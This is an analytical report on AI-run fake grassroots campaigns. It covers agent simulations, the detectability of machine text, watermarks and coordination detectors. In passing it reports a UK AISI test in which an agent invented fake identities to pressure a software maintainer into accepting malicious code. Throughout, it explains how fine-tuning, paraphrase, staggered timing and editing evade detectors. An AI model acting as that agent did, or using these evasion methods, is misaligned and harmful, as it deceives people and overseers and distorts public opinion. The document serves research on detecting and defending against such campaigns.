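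Officials' offices have to open the mail they receive, and someone logs each letter, sorts it by issue and perhaps answers it. AI has therefore cut the cost of a fake movement most for letters and written comments, which used to be expensive to write in distinct versions. The cost has fallen only somewhat for campaigns that need verified identities, willing recruits or an attentive public.

### What a troll farm's managers did

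Organising a fake movement used to be costly too. The 2018 US indictment of Internet Research Agency staff described a firm with hundreds of employees, including administrators and technical support. The firm split its writers into day and night shifts to match American time zones. Reviewers checked the output, and one faulted an employee for posting too little criticism of Hillary Clinton.

Agents can take over much of this work, since they don't need shifts and a prompt can replace a script. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) used a simulation to test whether they also need managers. The simulated social network was modelled on X and had 50 agents, all running on the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other forty played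 ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. Over 50 rounds, each agent saw a feed of recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow. No human directed the operators during a run.

The researchers varied only what information the operators had. Under "common goal", each operator had the objective but no list of its allies. Under "teammate awareness", the prompt also named the other nine. Under "collective decision-making", the operators also met in a private channel every five rounds, where they received reports on how their posts had done and each made three recommendations. A separate agent then merged these into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone to follow. The researchers ran each version three times.

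| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Density of links among operators (1 = everyone linked to everyone) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts' meaning (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
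| Overlap in which posts accounts re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Original posts carrying the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues stress that simply telling operators who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as meetings and a joint strategy. This holds for the links among operators, who were as tightly connected as those that deliberated. On measures closer to what a campaign wants, knowing their teammates gave operators only about half the gain that meetings and a joint strategy did. For instance, it achieved two fifths of the gain in hashtag use and three fifths of the gain in re-shares by ordinary users.

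Most of the coordination was already present among operators given only a shared goal. They sent 82% of their re-shares to one another, presumably because their instructions told them to promote posts with the campaign's hashtag. The main text states that no operators had explicit guidelines on coordinating, but the appendix describes the second group's teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the second group's improvement is less surprising, because it came partly from being told to cooperate.

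Greater coordination also brought the operators more attention, but not a broader audience. Ordinary users left about one comment for every three operator posts in all three versions, and the diversity of the users who engaged didn't change. More than 80% of sympathetic users took up the hashtag after ten or fewer exposures, while opponents needed many more. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that the network was so small that ten accounts soon ran out of new allies to follow, that one model played every part, and that they tested only one hashtag, with three runs per version.

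Still, the result is encouraging for an operator, because a list of account names takes almost no effort to write and did much of a manager's work. It also left the operators' posts much more alike than those of ordinary users, a trace that a human supervisor might have caught. Agents may even use fake supporters without anyone suggesting it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an agent in one of its cybersecurity tests had created fake online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

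### Eighty agents among two hundred simulated people

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether coordinated accounts can also change minds. They had 200 agents play people, with starting opinions and degrees of stubbornness taken from real Reddit users, and let them argue for 50 rounds about abortion, capitalism, feminism or Brexit. Then they repeated each discussion with 80 more agents that always argued against the initial majority.

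The campaign's effect depended heavily on the subject. Opposition to capitalism reached 35.2% of the simulated people with the campaign, compared with 2.0% without it. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20.0%, and support for Brexit from 8.0% to 29.5%, much of it from people who had taken no clear side. Opposition to feminism barely moved, from 0% to 0.5%. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the consensus on each subject, which they say was weak for capitalism. That explanation fits their figures poorly, because 89.4% of the simulated people favoured capitalism without the campaign, the largest majority of the four.

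They then varied the campaign on abortion. Five or twenty agents had no detectable effect, and opinion shifted only with forty, or one agent for every five people. Agents that posted every eighth round had little effect. When the campaign stopped after 10 rounds, opinion moved most of the way back, but when it stopped after 30 rounds, the shift lasted to the end.

In another test, with a smaller group of 50 simulated people, a single opposing agent raised opposition from 10.4% to 23.4% when half the group could see its posts, and to 42.9% when everyone could. One agent with a guaranteed audience had more effect than 80 agents had in the larger group. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that a fake movement would gain more by spending its money on reach than on more accounts.

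These results are weak evidence of how far real people would move, because the simulated people were language models, which may be more easily swayed than humans by whatever they have just read. The ratio of agents to people was also extreme, at 80 to 200. At that ratio, a sponsor with 20,000 fake accounts could cover a community of 50,000 if every member took part in the conversation. He and colleagues call their work a position paper and offer the simulations as proof of concept.

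### The swarm forecast and its doubters

The most prominent warning about AI-run fake movements is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper in *Science* by 22 researchers (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common objective while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets repeated a message until a recommendation algorithm picked it up, whereas a swarm could post different versions of one message in largely unrelated communities.

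They call the result "synthetic consensus," in which a view looks like the majority's because it turns up among gardeners, veterans and football fans. Kunst and colleagues expect cyborg propaganda to create the same false majority, but a swarm needs no real supporters to do so.

Some of the groundwork for this is documented. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, a companion essay for general readers, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst add that the US Justice Department disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm of 968 X accounts in July 2024. They also describe Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that advertises a way to coordinate actions on thousands of social media accounts. The advertising suggests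 that the company expects customers, but it doesn't show that the product works.

The remaining claims are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments on their audiences, settle into communities for years and wear down trust in courts and electoral commissions. They call these routes to harm conditional claims and name developments that could blunt them, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. None of their examples is a swarm that both meets all five parts of their definition and has shifted opinion in a real population. The companion essay, which is less guarded, describes a time "when it costs pennies to coordinate a fake mob". That is about right for generating the text but too low for the accounts, since even at X's average of 10 cents per verification, 20,000 accounts cost $2,000.

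The main counter-argument predates the Science paper. In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because misinformation was already plentiful and demand limits how much of it people consume. Astroturf isn't the same as misinformation, and a fake crowd can influence people who never went looking for it, but the argument still applies to any campaign that has to find an audience.

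According to Schroeder and colleagues, the Russian operation of 2016 had a narrow reach and no detectable effect because its human staff were too expensive and too slow to test and improve what they posted. A sceptic would say that the operation mostly reached people who were already convinced, and that faster writers would have reached the same people. The simulations can't show which explanation is right, because they give the campaign an audience from the start. In Orlando and colleagues' network, half of every feed was drawn at random from accounts that the user didn't follow, and one account in five belonged to the campaign.

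## Does the writing still give a fake away?

A sponsor can now buy 20,000 distinct letters for a few dollars, so the wording helps identify a fake campaign only if readers or software can still recognise machine-written prose.

### Two early tests on government mail

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the Harvard student Max Weiss used a program to write and submit 1,001 comments to a government website on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He describes the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. The proposal came from Idaho and each comment ran to 75–100 words, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). Weiss stopped once his comments made up more than half of the total, which Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?*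 (2020) puts at 1,810.

Weiss's comments differed in style and argument, unlike a template with a few words swapped. Some objected to red tape, others called the change immoral, and a few described experiences of families that didn't exist. The website blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but kept accepting comments from the others. Weiss asked people to sort a sample into human and machine comments, and they did no better than guessing. He then withdrew all 1,001 of his comments.

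In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested state legislators by sending more than 7,000 of them about 32,000 emails on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote the rest. In an account for the think tank Brookings, Kreps and Kriner write that reply rates for the two kinds of email differed by 2 percentage points, with no difference on three of the six issues.

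A reply is weak evidence that the office thought a person had written the email, since staff can send a standard answer to almost anything. But legislators' offices did treat the AI-generated emails nearly the same as the students' emails. Both sets were manufactured, since the students weren't writing as concerned constituents either.

### Readers against newer models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for a text-chat game. An interrogator spent five minutes chatting with a human and a program at the same time, then decided which was the human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the persona and 38% without it. The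 chatbots' default style therefore still gave them away, but one paragraph of instructions removed that giveaway.

People who often used chatbots were no better at the game. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or tried well-known tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions. A legislator's assistant reading a letter can't use either method.

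In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people read pairs of Reddit threads replying to the same post, one real and one written by a model. They mistook the model's thread for the real one 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 34% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3, although the prompt only asked the models to behave like Reddit users. The best readers relied mostly on style, such as a lack of sarcasm, too much politeness and too much explanation, all of which an operator can ask a model to change.

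Those readers knew that one thread in each pair was fake, but members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, had no such warning. From late 2024 into 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling the members or the moderators. Some accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers abandoned publication after an outcry. They reported in their draft that no member had raised the possibility that the comments were AI-written, and that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. The persuasion figure never went through review, but the lack of suspicion fits the other evidence, since people rarely look for machine authorship unless something prompts them to.

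People who regularly use chatbots for writing are much better than other readers at spotting AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half from models. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing felt confident but did no better than guessing, flagging 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. The five regular users flagged 93% of the same AI articles and 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. It was right on all 60 in the hardest batch, where the AI articles came from OpenAI's o1-pro and were written to disguise the model's style.

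The five experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says" where a model uses synonyms. The readers without this experience treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

This doesn't really contradict Jones and Bergen's result, because an article of several hundred words offers far more clues than a few lines of chat, and using a chatbot isn't the same as editing its prose every day. Individual readers were also unreliable. One of the five caught none of the disguised o1-pro articles, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in that batch. The accuracy came from the vote, which is expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article. At that rate, five readers would cost $200,000 for 20,000 letters,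 twice the estimated wage bill for writing the letters by hand. Letters are shorter than articles and wouldn't need the written explanations those readers supplied, but even at one minute a letter and $20 an hour, five readers would cost about $33,000.

Someone who knows the supposed author might do better than a stranger at spotting a fake. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. In 13 of 20 rounds, the participants correctly chose the real person over the system. In another 10 rounds, where a friend was also trying to imitate the author, they chose the system over the friend 7 times. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the study doesn't show that friends can spot an imitation, or that they can't. The paper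 also cites an earlier test in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers, and most officials are strangers to the people who write to them.

Carelessness still exposes some campaigns. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reconstructs how an AI-driven influence campaign produced its texts, partly from prompts that had leaked into them.

### How software scores a text

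AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text, mostly work in one of two ways. The first is to measure how predictable the words are. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then usually picking a likely one, whereas people more often pick an unlikely one. A detector runs the text through a model of its own and averages the surprise of each token:

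−(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

Some detectors use a language model to measure the average surprise per token in a passage. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 2 adds 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 adds 6 bits. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. An unusual subject raises the average whoever the author is, so a method called Binoculars divides it by the surprise expected from a second model's predictions for the same passage. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks whether they make it less probable, as they tend to do when a model wrote the text and had already chosen likely words.

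These scores work best when the detector can use the model that wrote the text. Somebody also has to set a cut-off between "human" and "machine" using similar texts.

The second approach is to train a classifier on thousands of examples labelled human or machine, from which it learns to tell them apart. It needs no access to the model that wrote the text, but it needs examples of that model's output or very similar text. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are trained on large collections of labelled examples.

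Dawkins and colleagues tested both approaches on social media posts about eleven contested subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They generated 505,159 posts with models from OpenAI and Meta and compared them with real tweets from before March 2022. Some posts came from ordinary models following a prompt, and others from models fine-tuned (trained further) on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets to pick up the style. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

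The table gives the share of posts that each method judged correctly. Half of the posts were human, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | GPT-4o with a prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, with its default cut-off | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The prompted posts were easy for the classifiers to catch because they were longer than people's tweets, used many emojis, and had few links or mentions of other users. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these differences. The 71.6% also overstates what a defender could achieve, since an operator would keep a fine-tuned model private. Dawkins and colleagues tested how well a defender could do with only a closely related model. A classifier trained on the output of one small fine-tuned Llama model identified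 that model's posts with 86.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 78.2% when the classifier was trained on the output of another version, fine-tuned on more of the same tweets, and to 56.1% when it was trained on the output of the ordinary version.

The operator in this study wasn't even trying to evade detection, only to sound like Twitter. But the study covers only short English posts, and short texts are hard for any detector because they contain little evidence. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of AI-written texts for testing detectors, notes that GPTZero accepts only texts of at least 250 characters, and most tweets are shorter. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that Pangram works best above 100 words. A 200-word letter is long enough for both, so detectors should do better on letters to officials than on social media posts, at least if the operator hasn't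 fine-tuned a model on real letters.

### Watermarks

A model's maker can make its text easier to identify by marking it as the model writes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check for the mark by counting the green tokens.

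If the lists are equal in size, a human-written 200-word letter of about 270 tokens would contain about 135 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the watermark raises the green share to 65%, the letter would contain about 176, which is 4.9 standard deviations above the human average. Fewer than one human letter in a million would score that high, so false positives, a major weakness of other detectors, would be very rare.

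The scheme fails when the text changes. If someone replaces half of the tokens with their own words, the count falls to about 155, only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and roughly one human letter in 140 would score that high by chance. The count would actually fall further, because changing one token also changes the lists for the next. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, a critical review of the field, also cite research on "watermark stealing", in which an attacker works out the hidden rule.

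The larger problem is that watermarking requires the model's maker to cooperate. A campaign operator who can choose between models will choose one without a watermark, and anyone who runs a downloaded model privately can leave out the marking step. A watermark would therefore mostly catch citizens using a popular chatbot.

### Newer results on edited text

Editing can also defeat detectors that don't depend on a watermark. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) works out when it makes detection impossible. The paper compares the model with the human writer whose habits are closest to the model's, and finds the token that the model favours most strongly relative to that writer. If the model is R times as likely as the writer to choose that token, a clever editor who can replace at least 1 − 1/R of the tokens can make the text follow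 exactly the same pattern as that person's writing, and no test can separate them. The editor must replace three quarters of the text when R = 4, but only one fifth when R = 1.25.

Below that limit, detection remains possible if the text is long enough. The proof simplifies language by letting each token depend on only a fixed number of earlier ones, and it assumes that the editor makes the worst possible changes. It still helps explain why fine-tuning is so effective, since bringing a model closer to real writers lowers R before any editing.

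Li and colleagues also propose a fix for detectors that average token scores, which a few extreme values can mislead. Suppose each of 190 machine tokens adds 0.5 towards a verdict of "machine", and an editor inserts ten rare words that each subtract 12. The total is 95 − 120 = −25, and the text passes as human. If the detector caps each token's subtraction at 2, the total is 95 − 20 = 75, and the text is caught. This "clipping" improved all seven detectors they tried on machine texts with 20% of the content replaced by human writing. Binoculars caught 27 percentage points more of the machine texts while still wrongly flagging about 5% of human ones. On a public benchmark with many types of disguise, the gains were often small. One detector's median improvement was 2.1 or 4.3 points, depending on whether Li and colleagues tuned the clipping to the amount of editing or to its type, neither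 of which a real defender would know.

### What a flag is worth

When few letters are machine-written, even a good detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose an office receives 20,000 letters, 10% of them machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those. The table shows how the outcome changes with the false positive rate, the share of human letters wrongly flagged. The last row keeps the lower rate but assumes a smaller share of machine-written letters.

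| Machine-written letters | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 900 | 67% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |

Published tests are often too small to show which row applies. In Russell and colleagues' test of 300 articles, Pangram caught 98% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 human ones. That is a false positive rate of 2%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 5.7%.

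Those human articles also came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, so they can't show how detectors treat people who are less sure of their English. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays non-native speakers wrote for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged more than half as AI-generated, probably because people writing in a second language stick to common words and familiar constructions. That makes their prose predictable, and many detectors measure predictability.

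Nobody seems to have shown that newer detectors have fixed this. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English and language background, and another that found bias against certain demographic groups. This sensitivity doesn't prove that the errors always hurt weaker writers, but an office should still assume that its false positives are unevenly spread. If 3,000 of the 18,000 human letters came from second-language writers whom the detector flagged 20% of the time, and it flagged everyone else 1% of the time, then 600 of the 750 wrongly flagged letters would be theirs, and a campaign by recent immigrants would look the most artificial.

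### From single messages to whole streams

Detector errors matter less when the question is about a group of letters, because an office that knows the error rates can correct for them. To estimate the share of machine-written letters, it subtracts the false positive rate from the share flagged, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false positive rate. In the table's second row, the detector flags 2,700 letters, or 13.5%. The estimate is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%, which is correct even though a third of the individual flags are wrong. If the office wrongly believed that the false positive rate was 1%, its estimate would be 14%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* similarly uses the detector Pangram to compare candidates, states and periods, not to classify single documents with certainty.

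The same logic can help find a campaign inside a stream of posts. Suppose a poor classifier flags 5% of human posts and only 60% of machine posts. In an hour with 200 human posts and 40 machine posts on a subject, it would flag about 34 of the 240. If all 240 were human, it would flag about 12, give or take 3 or 4. The hour would stand out, although nobody could say with confidence which posts were fake. In 2023 *Lost in Transformation*, from a group at the University of Münster, reported that unreliable classifiers could reveal campaigns, provided that a large amount of artificial content spread at once.

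In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, November 2026), Grimme mixed GPT-written messages into real data streams, scored each message with a trained classifier, and combined the scores by user, time window and topic. The method clearly recovered the planted campaigns. When he applied it to posts from the 2024 US presidential election, he found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

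The planted campaigns are the firmer evidence because Grimme knew the right answers. The second result can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of the real campaigns of 2024. Combining scores also doesn't help when a classifier flags machine and human posts at the same rate, as GPTZero did with fine-tuned posts. And a burst of AI-written posts could come from a real group whose members all use the same chatbot. Similar messages could likewise come from one, whether people or AI wrote them.

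### When the verdict is right

*AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, from the Technology Policy Institute, reports little AI text in two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. One concerned the move to internet-based telephone networks and the other the licensing of satellites. The detector Pangram scanned all 144 comments and classed 131 as fully human, 11 as containing traces of AI text and 2 as fully AI-generated. Two is about what a false positive rate of 1% would produce if every comment were human. But these were technical proceedings, and most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. The Technology Policy Institute warns that flooding is likelier in proceedings where the volume of comments can imitate public support.

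A comment with traces of AI can come from a real company and state its real position. Pangram split one such comment, a filing by the satellite operator Embratel, into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, on the company's background and its views on foreign ownership and surety bonds, scored 4% or less for AI. Most of the later passages, on more routine matters such as satellite spacing and orbital data reporting, scored above 50%. It looks as though lawyers wrote the parts that needed their knowledge and let a chatbot draft the rest. Similarly, the article about the scan opens by disclosing that Anthropic's Claude wrote all of it, from a researcher's prompts and a colleague's data.

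Genuine correspondents' use of AI is a deeper problem than detector error. The earlier calculation for the office with 20,000 letters treated "machine-written" and "fake" as the same thing. Suppose instead that AI wrote all 2,000 fake letters and also 30% of the 18,000 genuine ones. The detector still catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, so it now flags 1,800 fake letters, 4,860 genuine letters that AI wrote and 126 that people wrote themselves. Only 27% of the flagged letters are fake, compared with 91% before, even though the detector is just as accurate and AI did write nearly all the flagged letters.

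The 30% is an assumption, but as more ordinary people write with AI, we can certainly infer less from a flag about whether they mean what they say. Even a perfect detector would do little better. Geng and Poibeau add that people are picking up chatbots' habits in their own writing and speech, which will make human and AI text even harder to tell apart.

If officials made the opposite mistake and treated human prose as proof of sincerity, a sponsor with enough money could go back to hiring people to write. The letters that Davies Communications copied out by hand would pass an AI-text detector because people wrote them.

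## Can a fake crowd be spotted by how alike its members are?

Officials used to judge a pile of mail partly by its variety, and coordination detectors apply the same idea to social media. These programs look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would produce, comparing links, reposts and posting times as well as wording. They don't need to determine whether AI wrote a post, but they need an estimate of how similarly genuine people behave, and people with a common cause can behave very similarly.

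### How a coordination detector works

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that many later detectors follow. Researchers begin with a guess about what members of a campaign would do alike, such as promote the same website, and then take four steps:

1. They record traces of that behaviour for each account, such as the links it posted, the messages it reposted or the times at which it was active. They leave out accounts with too few traces to compare.
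2. They link two accounts when both left the same trace. Rare traces count for more, since it means little that two people shared the day's most popular video.
3. They normalise the links, so that accounts don't look alike merely because they post a lot.
4. They keep only the strongest links and treat each group of accounts that these still connect as a possible campaign.

A simple formula for the third step gives each pair of accounts the weight

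w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matches between the two accounts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts that each has published. In words, the weight is the number of matches divided by the geometric mean of the two accounts' output. Suppose two news channels each publish 1,000 posts in a fortnight and have 60 matches, because they report the same events. Two small channels publish 100 posts each and have 30 matches. A simple count puts the news channels first, but the formula gives them 60 / 1,000 = 0.06 and the small channels 30 / 100 = 0.30. If a channel with 1,000 posts and one with 40 have 20 matches, the weight is 20 / √40,000 = 0.10, which lies between the larger channel's share of matching posts (2%) and the smaller one's (50%).

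For the fourth step, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of links in one case and 0.5% in two others, and recommended that a person inspect the resulting groups. A cut-off like this always produces something to inspect, because any set of links has a top 1%, even if the people it links have never heard of one another.

A newer approach estimates how often chance alone would make two accounts so similar. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) in effect shuffle the records of who shared what, while preserving each account's number of posts and each link or hashtag's popularity. They then count how often the shuffled accounts are at least as similar as the real ones. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fixed cut-off would have treated them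 alike. But chance would produce similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier pair, because accounts that use hashtags hundreds of times end up sharing most of the popular ones.

Silva and colleagues combined this evidence across reposts, hashtags and links, and tested it on nine state-linked operations that a platform had exposed, using genuine accounts that had posted on related topics at around the same dates for comparison. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but the results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the genuine accounts tended to look more coordinated than the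 fake ones.

The test also included only accounts with enough traces to compare, which excluded about half of the roughly 9,800 known campaign accounts. An operator with many accounts could therefore escape this kind of detector by having each one do very little.

### Agents who cut corners

The firmest evidence that campaigns used to leave such traces comes from a case where the researchers knew the members in advance. South Korea's intelligence service ran a covert Twitter campaign around the 2012 presidential election, and court documents later revealed the accounts, whose names came from agents' laptops. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) used this case to study how such a campaign coordinates. The agents' routines and central instructions distinguished them from ordinary users, which a single account's features often can't do.

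*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to the archive of covert campaigns that Twitter had been publishing since 2018. It used two rules. Two accounts "co-tweet" if they post the same message within one minute of each other. They "co-retweet" if they retweet the same message within one minute of each other, which had to happen at least ten times to count. In campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, the rules caught an average of 74% of the accounts.

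To test whether the rules also caught ordinary people, Schoch and colleagues compared the fake accounts in six campaigns with users from the target country who tweeted about as much. In a stricter version, the comparison users had also used the campaign's hashtags in the same period. In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, the rules caught more than 80% of the fake accounts and about 1% of the ordinary users. The rules also linked accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists to others posing as Trump supporters, so the campaign showed up as one network even though its accounts took opposing sides.

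Schoch and colleagues explain the traces with principal–agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study work that an employer can't fully observe. A campaign's organiser (the principal) wants thousands of distinct, convincing characters, while the hired staff (the agents) mostly want to get through their shift. The organiser can't easily check how much effort went into each character, so staff post the same message from several accounts. They also tend to work only when supervised. The campaigns' tweets clustered in office hours, when ordinary users were less active, and fell off at weekends, or on Fridays in operations associated with Muslim-majority countries.

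Twitter may have found the accounts by similar means, in which case the 74% figure partly measures how well two versions of one test agree. Schoch and colleagues doubt this, because Twitter released an Iranian campaign's accounts in batches several months apart even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. The South Korean case doesn't have this problem.

The explanation doesn't apply to programs. A language model doesn't shirk, and a fresh paraphrase costs a small fraction of a cent, so an operator has little reason to let accounts repeat one another. A scheduler can also easily spread posts over an evening or a weekend. The traces that came from shirking should therefore disappear, although the people who set up the programs can still be careless. Posts could still be similar because programs running one campaign usually share a model, an instruction and a goal. The simulated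 operators described earlier posted messages with much the same meaning. If this reasoning is right, detectors of copying should fail against AI campaigns, but detectors of shared meaning might work.

### Planted campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested this on Telegram, a messaging platform where public channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages published between March and August 2025 by 195 channels following the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts. Telegram publishes no data on accounts it has removed, so nobody has a list of its real astroturf campaigns. They therefore had a language model write campaigns and added them to the collected data, without posting anything on Telegram.

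Most of the campaigns had ten channels, and a few had five or twenty. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one. Every day it published ten ordinary news posts as cover and four posts promoting the campaign's invented story, or just one promotional post in the quiet campaigns. The channels copied the message, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or retold it through their own personas. They posted within five minutes of one another or spread their posts over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some stories named an invented organisation, while others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers tried 20 combinations and generated each three times.

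They then ran five detectors, each of which looked for one kind of match between two channels:

- identical text within an hour;
- the same link within an hour;
- posts in the same two-minute intervals more often than the channels' activity would predict;
- similar wording within six hours;
- similar meaning within six hours, according to a model that can compare English sentences with Russian ones.

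A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest ties to other channels, weighted by the formula above. Without the weighting, large news channels ranked above the campaigns. The table shows the AUC of each detector for some of the ten-channel campaigns. The last column gives the average number of campaign channels in the similar-meaning detector's top ten.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning | True hits in top ten |
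|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, simultaneous, with link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, simultaneous | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| English and Russian, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Personas, staggered, vague story | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
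| Personas, staggered, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

The identical-text, link and timing detectors were perfect or nearly perfect when a campaign had the trait they track, and no better than about chance when it didn't. An operator can remove all three traits with almost no effort. The similar-wording detector held up better, but its AUC dropped to 0.63 for a paraphrased campaign of only five channels. The similar-meaning detector found every campaign whose channels promoted the story four times a day. It caught bilingual campaigns as easily as the others, and it kept working during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, when real channels were writing far more about the conflict.

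The quiet campaigns had an AUC of 0.94 or 0.87, yet at most one of the ten highest-ranked channels was fake. This can happen because real channels far outnumbered fake ones. With 195 real channels, an AUC of 0.87 means that about 25 of them (13%) rank above the average campaign channel, and an AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 do. Either number is enough to fill the first ten places. The AUC covers the whole ranking, including the many real channels near the bottom, but an analyst starts at the top and has time to check only some of the channels.

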